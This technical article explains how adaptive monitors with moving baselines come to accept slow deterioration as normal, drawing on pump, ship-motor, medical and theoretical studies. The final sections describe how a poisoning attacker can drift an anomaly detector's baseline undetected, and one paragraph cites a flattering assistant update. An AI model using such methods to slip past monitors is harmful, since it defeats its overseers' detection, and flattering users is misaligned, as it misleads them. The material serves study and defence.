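# Adaptive AI systems that learn a degrading environment as the new normal

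## What it means to learn deterioration as normal

Many AI systems keep adapting after deployment because the conditions they operate in keep changing. If those conditions worsen slowly, each new batch of data looks much like the last, and a system that relearns from recent data can come to treat a degraded state as normal without ever raising an alarm. This is a known problem in software that monitors machines and in models that keep training on live data. A looser version occurs in chat assistants trained on users' ratings.

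A sensor on a water pump's casing might measure vibration while software compares each reading with what is normal for that pump. *In-Situ Fault Detection of Submerged Pump Impellers* (2025) describes this arrangement for oil pumps, in which the system first establishes what normal vibration looks like and then flags statistical outliers. The water pump's software might recompute "normal" every Sunday from the past week's readings and sound an alarm when a reading is more than 20% above or below it. If a bearing starts to wear and vibration rises by 1% a week, no reading comes near the limit. After a year without an alarm, the pump vibrates about 68% more than it did when new. The first alarm comes when a mechanic fits a new bearing, because the healthy pump's vibration is far below the recomputed normal. If the software had compared every reading with those from the first week, it would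 have sounded the alarm after about nineteen weeks.

The pump example is invented, but its retraining schedule is realistic. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2024), a study of electric ship motors, describes retraining every week or every month as "arguably the most common approach in practice".

### Terms

In the pump's case, the baseline moved. A baseline is what a system currently treats as normal and judges new data against. A moving baseline is one that the system re-estimates from recent data. A fixed reference is a trusted sample or model from a known good period that later data cannot alter. *ECNN* (2025), which presents a vibration detector for industrial pumps, shows one way to get such a reference. It tunes the detector to each pump using only normal samples, on the assumption that a newly manufactured pump runs normally.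 If a pump left the factory with a bad bearing, the detector would learn that fault as normal.

Distribution shift is any change in the statistics of the data a system receives, and people call it drift when it is gradual. In covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Among the causes they list are cameras that blur and sensor mountings that degrade and shake. In concept shift the relation itself changes. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) states the distinction in symbols: with X for what doctors record about a patient and Y for the outcome, covariate shift alters the distribution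 of X and leaves the distribution of Y given X alone, while concept shift does the reverse. A new drug could bring about a concept shift, since patients with the same readings would then live longer. (Engineers often write "concept drift" for changes of either sort.)

None of these terms implies harm. Deterioration is change that makes outcomes worse by a standard that someone has to state. Nightfall changes nearly every pixel a camera records but damages nothing. Installing better cooling fans changes the relation between a motor's load and its temperature, but it is an improvement. A system can measure how far its data have moved and still have no information about whether the change is for the worse.

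### Where the baseline sits

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm when new data differ. Its baseline is fairly easy to find. It may be an alarm threshold, or a window of recent readings from which the software computes one. *Catching Every Ripple* (2026) uses a threshold that adapts, because large payments are typical in the holiday season but suspicious in a routine month. The baseline can also be a list of patterns. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, Park, Chiang and Milani (2025) built a detector that can add, switch off or revive normal patterns as data arrive. One of their examples is a heart trace, where the normal pattern for someone running differs from the normal pattern for someone standing. Every such design faces a difficulty they call "drift-anomaly ambiguity", in which an anomaly that keeps recurring may look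 regular enough to pass for the start of a new normal pattern.

Other systems store the baseline in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These include systems that use continual learning, which is training that continues after deployment as new data arrive, and test-time adaptation, which updates a deployed model on unlabelled inputs as they come in. The baseline cannot be read directly from the weights, and each update overwrites the last. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) demonstrated this overwriting on an industrial process monitor that used principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing many correlated sensor readings into a few numbers. After the experimenters retrained the monitor for a new operating mode, it had lost everything it had learned about the earlier ones.

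When a model adapts by updating its weights, it also reduces the errors that any alarm watching those errors relies on. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) followed forecasting models that adapted as they ran. After a large change in the data, the monitored score rose to between 6.9 and 42 times its usual level for 96 steps on four of the data streams, then fell to a third of the usual level or less over the next 96 steps. A monitor that took one reading every 96 steps would have seen at most one high value. In *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), an external alarm added up the errors of an adapting classifier. At a cautious setting, it caught fewer than 1% of changes, whatever their size. At a middle setting, it missed only 8% of changes when the error jumped by about 0.33, but 96% when the error jumped by 0.50, because the bigger shock made the classifier adapt faster. An adaptive model is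 supposed to recover, but in these runs the classifier recovered before anyone was alerted to the change.

A feedback-trained assistant is a conversational or coding model whose training rewards come partly from users' ratings or behaviour. Commonly, people rate or compare answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgments, and they then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The baseline therefore comes partly from the raters, who judge an answer partly by the answers they are used to, and partly from the reward model, which preserves their judgments from when developers collected them. When developers update the reward model with new ratings, the baseline moves with the raters. A side-by-side comparison also omits the answer that last year's assistant would have given. If both answers flatter the user, the rating records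 only which flattering answer the rater preferred. The best-known incident in this area is OpenAI's withdrawal of a fawning GPT-4o update in April 2025. The comparison with the pump is weaker here than for the other systems, because a pump monitor does not affect the vibration it measures, whereas an assistant's answers help shape what its raters expect.

### Why designers want adaptation, and how it goes wrong

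Designers usually don't freeze the baseline, even though the pump example suggests they should, because a frozen detector raises false alarms and a frozen model becomes outdated.

Tveten and Stakkeland had a combined 162 years of measurements from 45 motors on fifteen ships. They trained a model to predict the temperature of each motor's windings from its power, speed, torque and cooling conditions, and watched the gap between prediction and measurement for signs of overheating. On several ships the gap changed suddenly and stayed at its new level; in one case the windings ran about 7 degrees cooler than predicted. The cause turned out to be a maintenance operation that had changed the cooling. This was a concept shift in the strict sense, but it did not involve a fault.

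To test how such a shift affects a detector, they added simulated overheating faults to the real records. They also made a mirror-image version in which the motors ran hotter after maintenance instead of cooler. In the hotter version, a detector that did not adapt raised 189 false alarms, against 4 and 10 for two detectors that did. In the original, cooler version, the unadapted detector caught 93.1% of the faults, against 97.0% with adaptation, and typically took 82 minutes to detect them instead of 73. Freezing the baseline can therefore cause missed faults as well as false alarms, depending on the direction of the harmless change.

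Published guidance also encourages this. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2021), a manual for building machine-learning applications, lists worn parts and noisy, ageing sensors among the reasons models go stale, and advises that the model should adapt to them or that its owners should retrain it. A pump monitor updated this way would learn wear as normal. The advice is still sound for many models, such as those that predict how a worn machine will behave next, which must reflect its current condition. But a model meant to detect wear must compare the machine with its earlier condition, and updating the model to fit the worn machine removes that baseline. Studer and colleagues do tell developers to compare each updated model with its earlier versions, and they say that their process is not designed for safety-critical systems.

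There are, then, two opposite errors. A system can absorb a harmful change, or it can flag a harmless one. The ship data give some idea of the exchange rate between them. In the hotter version, the adaptive detectors that got rid of nearly all the false alarms caught 89.5% of the faults, where the unadapted one caught 93.6%. (The unadapted detector had an unearned advantage there, since the shift had already carried its readings part of the way to the alarm level.)

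In the worst case Tveten and Stakkeland describe, the detector adapts to a fault and so masks it. They guard against this with a time lag, which keeps the latest readings out of the estimate of what is normal. The safeguard relies on their assumption that faults develop over a few hours and that only changes lasting more than a day are drift. This is reasonable for overheating, which raises the temperature by 0.62 degrees a minute in their simulations. But the deterioration of a bearing that takes a year to fail would also count as drift, and the detector would adapt to it.

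The study also tested a fixed limit, an alarm at 130°C. It caught every simulated fault with at most one false alarm, but it typically gave 15 minutes' warning before failure, while the adaptive detectors gave 42 to 56. Setting the limit that low also required detailed knowledge of how the motors had run in the past. The study suggests running the two methods side by side.

Retraining a model that monitors a wind turbine may hide damage, but it is sometimes necessary. *Damage detection in operational wind turbine blades* (2021) describes models that were trained on one early period of a turbine's life and not updated afterward. Their predictions grew less accurate before inspectors found damage to a blade midway through the seventh year. The growing error was the warning, and frequent retraining might well have erased it. The study also concludes that retraining is essential after every repair,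 because the repaired blade differs from the one the model learned.

### Shifting baseline syndrome

The idea is older in ecology, where it is called shifting baseline syndrome. In "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries" (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that fisheries scientists tend to treat the stocks they found at the start of their careers as natural and measure decline from there, which leaves out earlier losses. Each generation therefore accepts a more depleted sea as normal. The evidence for the syndrome is now fairly broad. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, gathered 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive environmental change. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures that pointed clearly one way or the other. This count doesn't show how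 large the differences are, and the studies were of middling quality.

The comparison with machines holds in one respect, which is that the reference point moves with the observer. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* distinguishes personal amnesia, in which one person's sense of change no longer matches the actual change, from generational amnesia, in which younger people never knew the earlier state. A monitor that relearns every week resembles the forgetful individual, while a replacement model trained only on recent data is more like the younger generation.

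The analogy between machines and people doesn't hold for memory. Nobody can restore a retired fisherman's sense of what a good catch was in 1960, but an engineer can easily store an exact copy of last year's model or the first week's vibration readings, so whether a machine loses its old reference is a design choice.

But stored records help only if someone uses them. The lynx and wolf paper describes the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, where historical records show vast ecological changes since the early nineteenth century. When the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee set restoration objectives for the area in 2012, it used data from the previous ten years and did not use the older records of a richer sea.

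### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical results can establish limits that no tuning will remove, provided a real system meets their assumptions. In *The Price of Self-Calibration*, Atarmla (2026) analyses a monitor that keeps adjusting its alarm threshold to hold the false alarm rate steady, and proves that the same mechanism absorbs slow change. In one simulation with a target alarm rate of 10%, a sudden fault temporarily pushed the rate to 26%, while a slow fault that grew to twice the size never pushed it above 14%. A steady alarm rate is therefore not evidence that the monitor would notice a slow fault. The exact results hold for one simple updating rule applied to a single stream of scores, and how far they apply to a large neural network is a separate question.

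Experiments are useful here because the experimenter knows when the damage began and how fast it grew. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots at a range of speeds and found a sharp boundary between slower corruption, which almost never set off a detector, and faster corruption, which almost always did. The robots' predictive models did not retrain during the test, and the detectors compared new errors with errors from before the corruption began. The detectors missed the slow change because it was lost in ordinary noise, not because the models had learned it as normal. A fixed reference does not by itself prevent this kind of failure.

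Records of deployed systems are the only direct evidence that adaptive systems learn deterioration as normal outside the laboratory. A monitor that has done this logs no warning of the decline, so the failure is discovered only through an inspection, a breakdown or an engineer's own investigation. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how common the failure is.

Tests of remedies can show whether a stored reference or outside information helps detect what a moving baseline misses, and how many false alarms it adds. They can also reveal unused signals. In *Towards zero-configuration condition monitoring based on dictionary learning*, Martin-del-Campo and Sandin (2015) kept a monitor learning vibration patterns while a ball bearing developed a fault, much as in the pump example. The rate at which the learned patterns changed shifted markedly when the bearing became faulty.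 A system that relearns "normal" may therefore still provide a warning if someone records how fast it is relearning. Such tests cover only the faults that the testers thought to include, and most of those develop faster than wear that builds up over a year.

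## Theory: why the data alone cannot say whether a change is harmful

A hypothetical company monitors 1,000 pumps and sorts each pump's vibration into low, middle or high. In the first year, mechanics open every pump. They find a faulty bearing in every pump with a middle or high reading, and the rest are sound, so the company decides to flag any reading above low. Over the next two years the readings gradually rise, and nobody opens a pump. Two explanations fit the new readings equally well.

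| Reading | Pumps in year 1 | Pumps in year 3 | Faulty in year 3 if bearings wore | Faulty in year 3 if mountings changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 940 | 790 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 40 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| High | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the bearings have worn, 210 pumps are faulty, up from 60, and the old rule still flags exactly those. If a contractor has instead been moving the pumps onto lighter mountings that shake more, still only 60 are faulty, and the old rule wrongly flags 150 sound pumps, an error rate of 15%. A system that relearns "normal" and flags only high readings makes no mistakes if the mountings changed, but misses 150 faulty pumps if the bearings wore.

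Suppose the readings also arrive in the same order in both worlds. A procedure that uses only the readings then has identical input in both, so it must give the same answer in both. If it answers that the old rule is still right, it is wrong in the world with new mountings, and if it answers that the rule has failed, it is wrong in the world with worn bearings. Randomising doesn't help, because a procedure that endorses the old rule with probability *p* errs with probability *p* in one world and 1 − *p* in the other, and one of those is at least a half. Any estimate of the rule's error rate must also be the same in both worlds. The true rates are 0% and 15%, so the estimate will be at least 7.5 percentage points off in one of them. These limits hold regardless of how much data there is or how sophisticated the procedure is.

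An engineer might still reasonably guess that the cause is wear, because bearings do wear, but that guess rests on experience with pumps and not on the data stream.

Faults can become more common without any change in the readings, as would happen if the company began buying cheap bearings that crack without vibrating more. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives the general argument that any statistic a monitor computes from the inputs alone keeps the same distribution as long as the inputs do. A model's predictions and confidence scores are also computed from the inputs, so including them in the monitor adds no new information about the correct answers.

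Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, built a version of the two worlds from a music streaming service's records. Their model predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. In one scenario, users listened less and more of them left. In the other, a simulated database failure set recorded activity to zero for a random half of the rows, but the users behaved as before. They then estimated, without using the new outcomes, the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed leavers and false alarms. An estimator that assumed users had changed was off by 0.01 when they had and by 0.16 when the database had failed. An estimator that assumed a recording fault was off by 0.05 when the database had failed and by 0.41 when users had changed. When both happened together, assuming that performance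 had not changed was off by 0.06, a smaller error than either estimator made.

### The impossibility results

The best-known formal treatment is by Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Their learner receives old examples with labels, meaning the correct answers, and new examples without them. It has to produce a rule that does nearly as well on the new data as the best rule in some permitted family, such as all rules of the form "answer 1 below this threshold". They consider three assumptions that might make this possible:

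- The old and new inputs have similar distributions, by a measure suited to the family of rules.
- Some single rule in the family does well on both the old data and the new.
- The shift is a covariate shift, so the relation between input and correct answer has not changed.

Earlier work had shown that the first two assumptions together are enough. The 2010 theorems show that neither is enough when combined only with covariate shift. In either case, for any learning method and any amount of data, the new inputs can be labelled so that, with probability at least one half, the method's rule is wrong at least half the time.

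As in the pump example, the proof compares two possible worlds. Their labels agree wherever the old data lie and are opposite wherever the new data lie. The learner receives the same input in both worlds. Whatever rule it produces, its error rates on the new data in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

Covariate shift, the assumption that the old relation between inputs and answers still holds, contributes little, as one of the paper's examples shows. The old inputs sit at odd multiples of a small number and all have the answer 0, while the new inputs sit at the even multiples in between and all have the answer 1. No input occurs in both sets, so the data are consistent with an unchanged relation. The two sets interleave so finely that their distributions look almost the same, yet the best threshold rule for the old data is wrong on nearly all the new data.

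A common way to adapt is to retrain with more weight on the old examples that resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues describe a task in which this cuts the error on new data from 100% to almost zero. When they flip the new labels, the same procedure raises the error from zero to almost 100%. With a small modification to the examples, the learner cannot tell the two tasks apart, even though adapting helps in one and does great harm in the other, as relearning "normal" does for the pumps.

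These theorems concern learning a new rule, whereas a monitor only has to estimate how well an existing model is doing. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this is in general no easier. Even with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions leave a single possible relation between the new inputs and their correct answers. If two relations remain possible, some classifier will be more accurate under one than under the other. Anyone who knew the relation could also write down the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is as hard as finding that classifier. Therefore, no single estimation method works for every kind of shift.

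### Assumptions that restore an answer

Under pure covariate shift, one can estimate the error by reweighting the old labelled examples to match the new mix of inputs. Under pure label shift, the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before, and estimating the error requires a different reweighting. Garg and colleagues show that the two assumptions lead to different error estimates from the same data.

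Noisier pumps show how much the results differ under the two assumptions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pumps are faulty at first, and that 90 of the faulty pumps and 90 of the 900 sound pumps read high. A rule that flags high readings makes 100 mistakes. Later 340 pumps read high. Under label shift, 300 pumps must now be faulty, and the rule still makes 100 mistakes. Under covariate shift, half of the pumps that read high are still faulty, as are 1 in 82 of the rest, so about 178 pumps are faulty and the rule makes about 178 mistakes.

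Slow deterioration can make both answers wrong. If 100 pumps are still faulty and loosening mounts have pushed 160 more sound pumps into the high band, 340 pumps again read high. Of these, 250 are sound, and the rule makes 260 mistakes in total.

The covariate shift assumption fails whenever the instrument decays. As a sensor works loose and picks up less vibration, the same reading indicates a more worn bearing than before, so the relation between reading and fault changes even though the physics of bearings does not. Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of new input must appear among the old labelled examples. A machine that keeps deteriorating will eventually produce readings higher than any in the labelled sample, for which there are no examples to reweight. Overlap may not be enough in practice. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found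 that even under very strong assumptions the number of examples required grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

Label shift suits a rise in sudden failures, because this year's broken pumps look like last year's. It is a poor fit for gradual wear. A fleet that is wearing out contains many pumps with half-worn bearings, which resemble neither the sound pumps nor the faulty ones in the original sample. A method that recognises only those two classes has to count each half-worn pump as some mixture of them.

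A more popular assumption is that the relationship between a model's confidence and its errors stays stable. Garg and colleagues based a simple method on this. They use old labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of examples below it equals the model's error rate. If the model is wrong 8% of the time, 8% of the old examples fall below the threshold. They then apply the same threshold to the new data, and if 14% of examples fall below it, the estimated error is 14%. Across standard image and text tests, the estimates were typically within 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points of the true error. When the new data contained subgroups missing from training, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal within a known category, the typical error of the better-performing version of the method ranged from about 7 to 18 points.

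During a slow decline, a model can become less accurate without becoming less confident. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that confidence may stop tracking accuracy under distribution shift, and that scores based on agreement between models can rise while the predictions are consistently wrong. Some test-time adaptation methods add to this risk by training the model to be less uncertain on the new inputs, so its confidence can rise whether or not its accuracy does.

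Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, state the condition this link must meet for their confidence-based alarm. Roughly, cases where the model is unsure but right must not become more common than on the original data, except to the extent that cases where it is sure but wrong make up the difference. This condition protects against false alarms but does not guarantee detection, since a model that grows confidently wrong can easily satisfy it without triggering the alarm.

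### Whether real systems face the worst case

A natural objection is that the impossibility proofs rely on contrived labellings, whereas real changes aren't chosen to defeat the learner. Ben-David and colleagues themselves write that adaptation "clearly" works in practice. Label-free estimation also has quite a good record, which recent work has extended. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most errors of its preferred estimator stayed below 0.1 as conditions changed. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that compares a model's predictions with those of plausible alternative models, on the theory that these disagree more where the original is unreliable. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict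 which patients would die within 14 days. Its performance barely dropped in later years, and the monitor rarely raised an alarm. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on increasingly different age groups, performance fell and the monitor flagged the drop.

These successes are strong evidence that label-free monitoring can be useful, but they don't contradict the theorems, because each depends on an assumption about the kind of change, and that assumption comes from outside the stream. The radar estimator uses the mix of classes in the training data as its reference, which would go out of date if the real mix drifted. The formal guarantee from Nguyen and colleagues requires that the correct answer for a given patient has not changed and that the inputs have moved only a limited distance. It therefore covers a hospital that starts seeing older patients, but not one where care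 slowly gets worse and patients with the same readings die more often. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains its estimator on many other models and data sets where the true accuracy is known, so it depends on the next shift resembling the ones in those examples. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), which also proposes a label-free monitor, acknowledges that its method does not overcome the impossibility results.

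In these tests, the researchers could check the estimates because they had the true labels. An operator without labels cannot tell whether the current shift is one for which the estimate is accurate. Good average accuracy offers limited reassurance, since a monitor is meant to catch unusual cases.

### Why labels are not enough

A mechanic could open a few pumps with middle readings to see whether they are faulty, and those labels would distinguish the two pump worlds. But they would show only whether the rule is still right, not whether things have got worse. If the bearings have worn, the old rule makes no mistakes even though the number of faulty pumps more than triples.

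*Conformal Blindness* (Szabadváry, 2026) constructs an extreme case in which predictions stay accurate despite an enormous change. The monitor has access to the correct answers and checks whether they remain as typical, given the inputs, as the original data would lead one to expect. Input and outcome both started with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the outcome rose by half a unit on average for each unit of input. When both averages jumped to 2, which broke that relation, the monitor's measure of evidence for a change passed 10²⁵⁵. When the input's average jumped to 20 and the outcome's to 10, which preserved the relation, the monitor detected nothing, and the predictions remained valid and just as precise. Whether such a change is harmful depends on what the outcome is. If it were patients' blood pressure, a rise of ten standard deviations would be catastrophic, even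 though the model would still predict it accurately.

The harm can also become part of the labels. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients and decides to keep it for those with the longest expected survival. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

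In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With treatment, 60 of the patients with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast ones survive six months. Without treatment, 60 patients with slow tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast ones do, so 20 more people die under the new policy. Meanwhile, the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor (with ties counting half), rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Every label correctly records whether the patient survived. But a model retrained on those labels would learn 20% as the ordinary survival rate for fast-growing tumours, and nothing in the labels would show that the rate had once been 40%.

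Accuracy can also fall because a model is helping patients. If doctors act on predicted heart attacks and prevent them, the predictions look less accurate. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a rise in AUC after deployment means harm in two of four situations and benefit in the other two. The difference depends on whether the predicted outcome is desirable and whether the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and the labels record neither fact. The researchers conclude that accuracy is the wrong primary measure for monitoring a medical model.

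The loss can also become hard to reverse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model that rules out ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If ECMO later improved enough to save these patients, the hospital's data would not show it, because they would never receive the treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That might well help, but it requires a record of which outcomes were influenced, in addition to who lived and who died.

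In the medical cases, nearly everyone agrees that more deaths are worse, but there is no such agreement about some other changes. *Tracking Adaptation Time*, by Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, examines a collection of American high-school portraits from 1930 to 2013, on which models learn to classify students as male or female. The two groups are mostly easy to separate in the portraits from 1955 to 1964, but they increasingly overlap in later decades. The researchers suggest this may be because students' looks became more varied. Two people who agree on every label could still disagree about whether the change is harmful. Someone who runs the classifier could reasonably call it a decline, since the pictures now carry less of the information the software needs. Someone else could see young people with more freedom in how they look and not consider the falling accuracy a loss.

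Iovine and colleagues divide an older model's accuracy by that of a model trained on data from the year in question, to distinguish the older model's failure to adapt from an increase in the data's difficulty. This works for their purpose, but if the ratio were used to detect decline, its baseline would change with the data. If a model scored 95% in its own year, and decades later both it and a newly trained model scored 75%, the ratio would be 1, its best possible value.

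## Theory: how far slow change can carry a moving baseline

Even if an operator has decided that any lasting rise in a reading counts as deterioration, a monitor with a moving baseline can miss the rise if it is slow enough. For simple monitors, a little algebra gives the speed below which a trend does not trigger the alarm and the distance it can then move the baseline, which is often unlimited.

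### A running average under a steady trend

Once a day, a company measures its website's latency, the time a server takes to answer a request. Random variation in the readings has a standard deviation σ of 2 milliseconds (ms). An alarm goes off when a reading is more than 6 ms above the baseline, which is *k* = 3 standard deviations. The baseline is a running average that the software moves a fraction *a* = 0.05 of the way toward each new reading.

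Latency then starts to rise by *s* = 0.05 ms a day. Leaving the noise aside for now, let *g* be the gap between today's reading and the baseline the software compares it with. Today's update closes *ag* of that gap, and tomorrow's reading is higher by *s*, so

tomorrow's gap = (1 − *a*)*g* + *s*.

The gap *g* stops changing when the amount the update removes, *ag*, equals the amount the trend adds, *s*. It therefore settles at *s*/*a* from any starting point, since a smaller gap grows and a larger one shrinks. An alarm set at *k*σ misses the trend when *s*/*a* is less than *k*σ, or *s* is less than *k*σ*a*.

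In the example, the gap settles at 0.05/0.05 = 1 ms and the critical speed is 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 ms a day. After two years, latency has risen by 36.5 ms, but a typical reading is still only 1 ms above the baseline. A baseline frozen at the start would be 6 ms behind by day 120, and from then on at least half of all readings would set off the alarm.

The average age of the data gives the same lag. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, shows that the data in a running average are on average 1/*a* steps old, which is 20 days here. The baseline therefore matches the latency of 20 days ago, which was 1 ms lower. The data in a plain average of the last *m* readings have an average age of (*m* + 1)/2, so a 39-day window would have the same lag.

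When daily readings are noisy, a trend slower than the critical speed can still set off the alarm. If the variation is independent from day to day and follows a bell curve, a trend of 0.15 ms a day, half the critical speed, sets off the alarm about once a fortnight, and an engineer would probably notice. The trend of 0.05 ms a day produces about five alarms in two years, compared with about one for a server with no trend. The next day's reading would usually be back within the limit, so an engineer who looked into any one of the five alarms could reasonably put it down to chance.

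Two common refinements make the alarm worse at detecting a steady trend. The first is to recompute the standard deviation, as well as the average, from recent readings. A trend spreads out the readings in the window, so a steeper trend widens the gap but also raises the alarm limit. With a 39-day window, once the trend has filled the window, the average gap cannot exceed about 1.8 of the recomputed standard deviations, however steep the trend. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off when a very steep trend began, but afterwards only by chance.

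The second refinement is to estimate the trend and add it to the baseline. Nau describes a standard method that keeps separate running estimates of the level and the slope. This removes the lag, which helps with forecasting. But without a lag, a steady rise of any speed leaves an average gap of zero, so an alarm on the gap cannot detect it. The software still estimates the slope, which would be 0.05 ms a day, so a second alarm on the slope could detect the rise.

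### An attacker who chooses the speed

Ordinary wear goes undetected only if it happens to be slow enough, but an attacker can choose how fast the data changes. In a poisoning attack, the attacker feeds a learning system data chosen to change what it learns. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far such an attacker can move the baseline of a simple anomaly detector.

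The detector represents each item, such as a request to a web server, as a point in a space with many dimensions. Its baseline is the centre, or average position, of the normal points. It flags any new point more than a fixed radius from the centre and updates the centre only with points it has accepted. The attacker wants it to accept a particular malicious request that lies outside the radius. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector's exact state and can add data but not change what is already stored.

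The attacker's best strategy is to place each hostile point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious request. The detector accepts the point, the centre moves slightly, and the attacker places the next point on the new edge. Kloft and Laskov measure progress as the displacement *D*, which is how many radii the centre has moved in the attacker's direction.

Suppose first that the detector remembers everything. It starts with *n* stored points and the attacker adds *i* more. Each hostile point is one radius from the current centre but is only one point among a growing number, so the first moves the centre by 1/(*n* + 1) of a radius, the second by 1/(*n* + 2), and so on. The sum of these steps is less than the area under the curve 1/*x* between *n* and *n* + *i*, which gives

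*D* ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

Now suppose that the detector has a fixed window of *n* points. In the version that Kloft and Laskov analyse in most detail, the detector makes room for each new point by removing one point's worth of the current average. Every hostile point then moves the centre by exactly 1/*n* of a radius, however many came before it, so

*D* = *i*/*n*.

With 1,000 stored points, moving the centre by three radii takes at least about 19,100 hostile points if the detector has unlimited memory, but only 3,000 if it has a fixed window. For six radii the numbers are about 402,000 and 6,000.

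The fixed-window detector follows the same rule as the latency monitor, with *a* = 1/*n* and the radius in place of the 6 ms limit. The attacker's progress of 1/*n* of a radius per point is therefore the critical speed *k*σ*a* in different units. So the optimal attack is the fastest steady trend that doesn't trigger the alarm. Slower wear also moves the baseline, but takes longer.

Changing which points the detector forgets does not solve the problem. Removing a random point gives the same result on average, and removing the oldest also lets the attacker plan each step. Kloft and Laskov expected removing the stored point nearest to the new one to work better, since this keeps the stored points varied. In simulations with 100 stored points, the attack still advanced at a steady rate, which was slow in two dimensions but faster in high dimensions than against the ordinary fixed window. They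 also attacked a detector of this type trained on 250 real web requests. Each of 20 known exploits got through after the attacker added points equal to between 2% and 35% of the number stored.

### Healthy data as an anchor

So far the attacker has supplied all of the new data. If hostile points make up only a share *v* of the data and the rest is normal traffic, the centre can't travel indefinitely. Suppose it has already moved *D* radii. The next point is hostile with probability *v* and pushes the centre on by 1/*n* of a radius. Otherwise the point is harmless and lies, on average, at the original centre, so it pulls the centre back by *D*/*n*. The expected change in one step is

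[*v* − (1 − *v*)*D*]/*n*,

which is zero when *D* = *v*/(1 − *v*). The expected displacement climbs toward that value and never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the centre by about 0.053 radii on average, and one who controls 20% can move it by 0.25. If the malicious request is further away than that, the attack should fail, apart from chance fluctuations that shrink as the window grows. (A sentence just after this result in the paper prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

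Kloft and Laskov checked this against ten days of web traffic at a German research institute. For the 20 exploits, the formula predicted that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. They simulated the attack for the exploit furthest from normal traffic, which had the 15.2% prediction. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, so the theory is quite accurate when its assumptions hold.

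The bound assumes that the detector accepts every harmless point. In practice, a detector whose centre has moved starts to reject some of them, which weakens the pull back toward the original position. Kloft and Laskov suggest turning off updates when the false-alarm rate passes a limit. Their second theorem assumes that the detector then returns to a safe earlier state. With a false-alarm limit of 0.5% and an attacker who controls 5% of the data, the bound rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

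A more important assumption is that harmless data do not drift. In the theorem, every harmless point comes from one fixed distribution whose average is the original centre. But people use moving baselines because harmless data do drift, and Kloft and Laskov point out that network traffic changes with the time of day. The strongest guarantee therefore applies where a moving baseline is least necessary, because if harmless data did not drift, the operator could freeze the baseline and an attacker could not move it at all.

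More recently, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculated limits on the harm an attacker can do by watching a model learn and adjusting each hostile point in response. Their concerns include language models that learn from untrusted users' feedback. Their framework covers many more kinds of learner than the centroid detector, but it still assumes that, apart from a fixed share of hostile points, the data comes from an unchanging distribution.

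Kloft and Laskov don't discuss ordinary deterioration, but one can extend their calculation to it. If the healthy data themselves move, each harmless point pulls the centre toward the data's current position. The bound *v*/(1 − *v*) then limits how far an attacker can push the centre ahead of the current data, but not how far the centre can move from its original position, because the harmless points no longer pull it back there. With no attacker, the centre follows the data indefinitely at a distance of *s*/*a*, as in the latency example.

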